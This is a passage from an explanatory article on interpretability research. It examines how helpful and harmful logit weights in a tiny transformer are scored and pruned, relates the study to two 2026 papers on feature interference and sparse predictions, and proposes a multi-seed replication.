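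This could explain the one exception in the pruning results. When the researchers pruned each family of weights separately, pruning by effectiveness worked better than pruning by size for all but the negative weights from features to logits, many of which may be suppressors of this kind. The method makes further simplifications for attention scores, treating repeated uses of a weight in one text as independent and ignoring some of the ways that features vary together. Turner, Wu and Batson acknowledge that a field called singular learning theory studies the geometry that such local approximations miss.

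Both scores also depend on the choice of zero. Subtracting 2 from every logit weight of a source changes no prediction, but a weight of 2 becomes 0, and its effectiveness and helpfulness both fall to zero. The two formulas delete the raw weight, so unless one centres the weights first, as Bricken and colleagues did, part of a score may come from a constant that has no effect on predictions.

The cause of the harmful weights is also only partly known. The training loss was still falling when training ended, and training has very little to correct in pairs such as "IN" and "utions". Some harmful weights could therefore be leftovers from the random starting values that longer training would have removed. Continuing the run and checking which harmful weights persist would separate these leftovers from weights that the narrow residual stream makes unavoidable.

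### Sparse predictions in a dense model

As of early October 2026, no one appears to have replied directly to the study or replicated it. Two papers from September 2026 bear on it indirectly.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) argues that overlap between features is by itself a poor measure of interference. The paper's measure combines overlap with how the features are used, which separates helpful interactions from harmful ones, and frequent weak interactions from rare strong ones. In sparse autoencoders with constrained designs, the paper finds less overlap specifically among features that are active together. It studies features rather than logit weights, but its argument parallels the one for effectiveness, since a large overlap matters only if the text activates the features involved.

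In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) finds that a single prediction needs far fewer neurons and attention channels than the tiny model's density would suggest. Contributions to a logit can be positive or negative, and most of them cancel. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. A few dozen components account for most of a prediction when measured against that net contribution. In a model with the GPT-2 small architecture, keeping eight components at the position where the model makes the prediction, and setting all others there to zero, was enough to produce the same token. Eight random components never did so in 115 tests.

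The two findings are compatible, because one describes a single prediction and the other a whole model. In the tiny transformer, only two of the 5,120 possible inputs are active at each position, one for the token and one for the position, so a prediction uses about 0.04% of the direct weights to the logits. Other predictions use other weights, and over enough text a large share of the weights help with some prediction. This is also why attribution graphs can be small even when the whole model is dense. The cancelling contributions in Oskin's models aren't necessarily interference. Oskin attributes them to carrying and organising information in the residual stream, and testing whether they help or harm would require something like the helpfulness score.

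### The missing second seed

Turner, Wu and Batson studied a single trained transformer, so their results don't show whether its helpful weights would recur in a second one. The 2023 comparison addressed that question and could show that two models agreed on some weights, but it couldn't show what the other weights did.

The tiny transformer suits this question because one can compare its token-to-logit weights directly between seeds, and calculating their helpfulness takes little compute. One could train it with several seeds, centre the weights of each input token, and compare how closely the seeds agree on helpful weights with how closely they agree on harmful ones.

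If the helpful weights agreed across seeds and the harmful ones did not, comparing against a second seed would be a good way to filter out interference, at least in models like this one. If "IN" pointed to "utions" in every seed, the training data would be pushing separate models towards the same mistakes, and agreement between models would not be evidence that a weight is useful. Weights that are helpful in one seed and absent in another would show that two models can learn different things and predict equally well.
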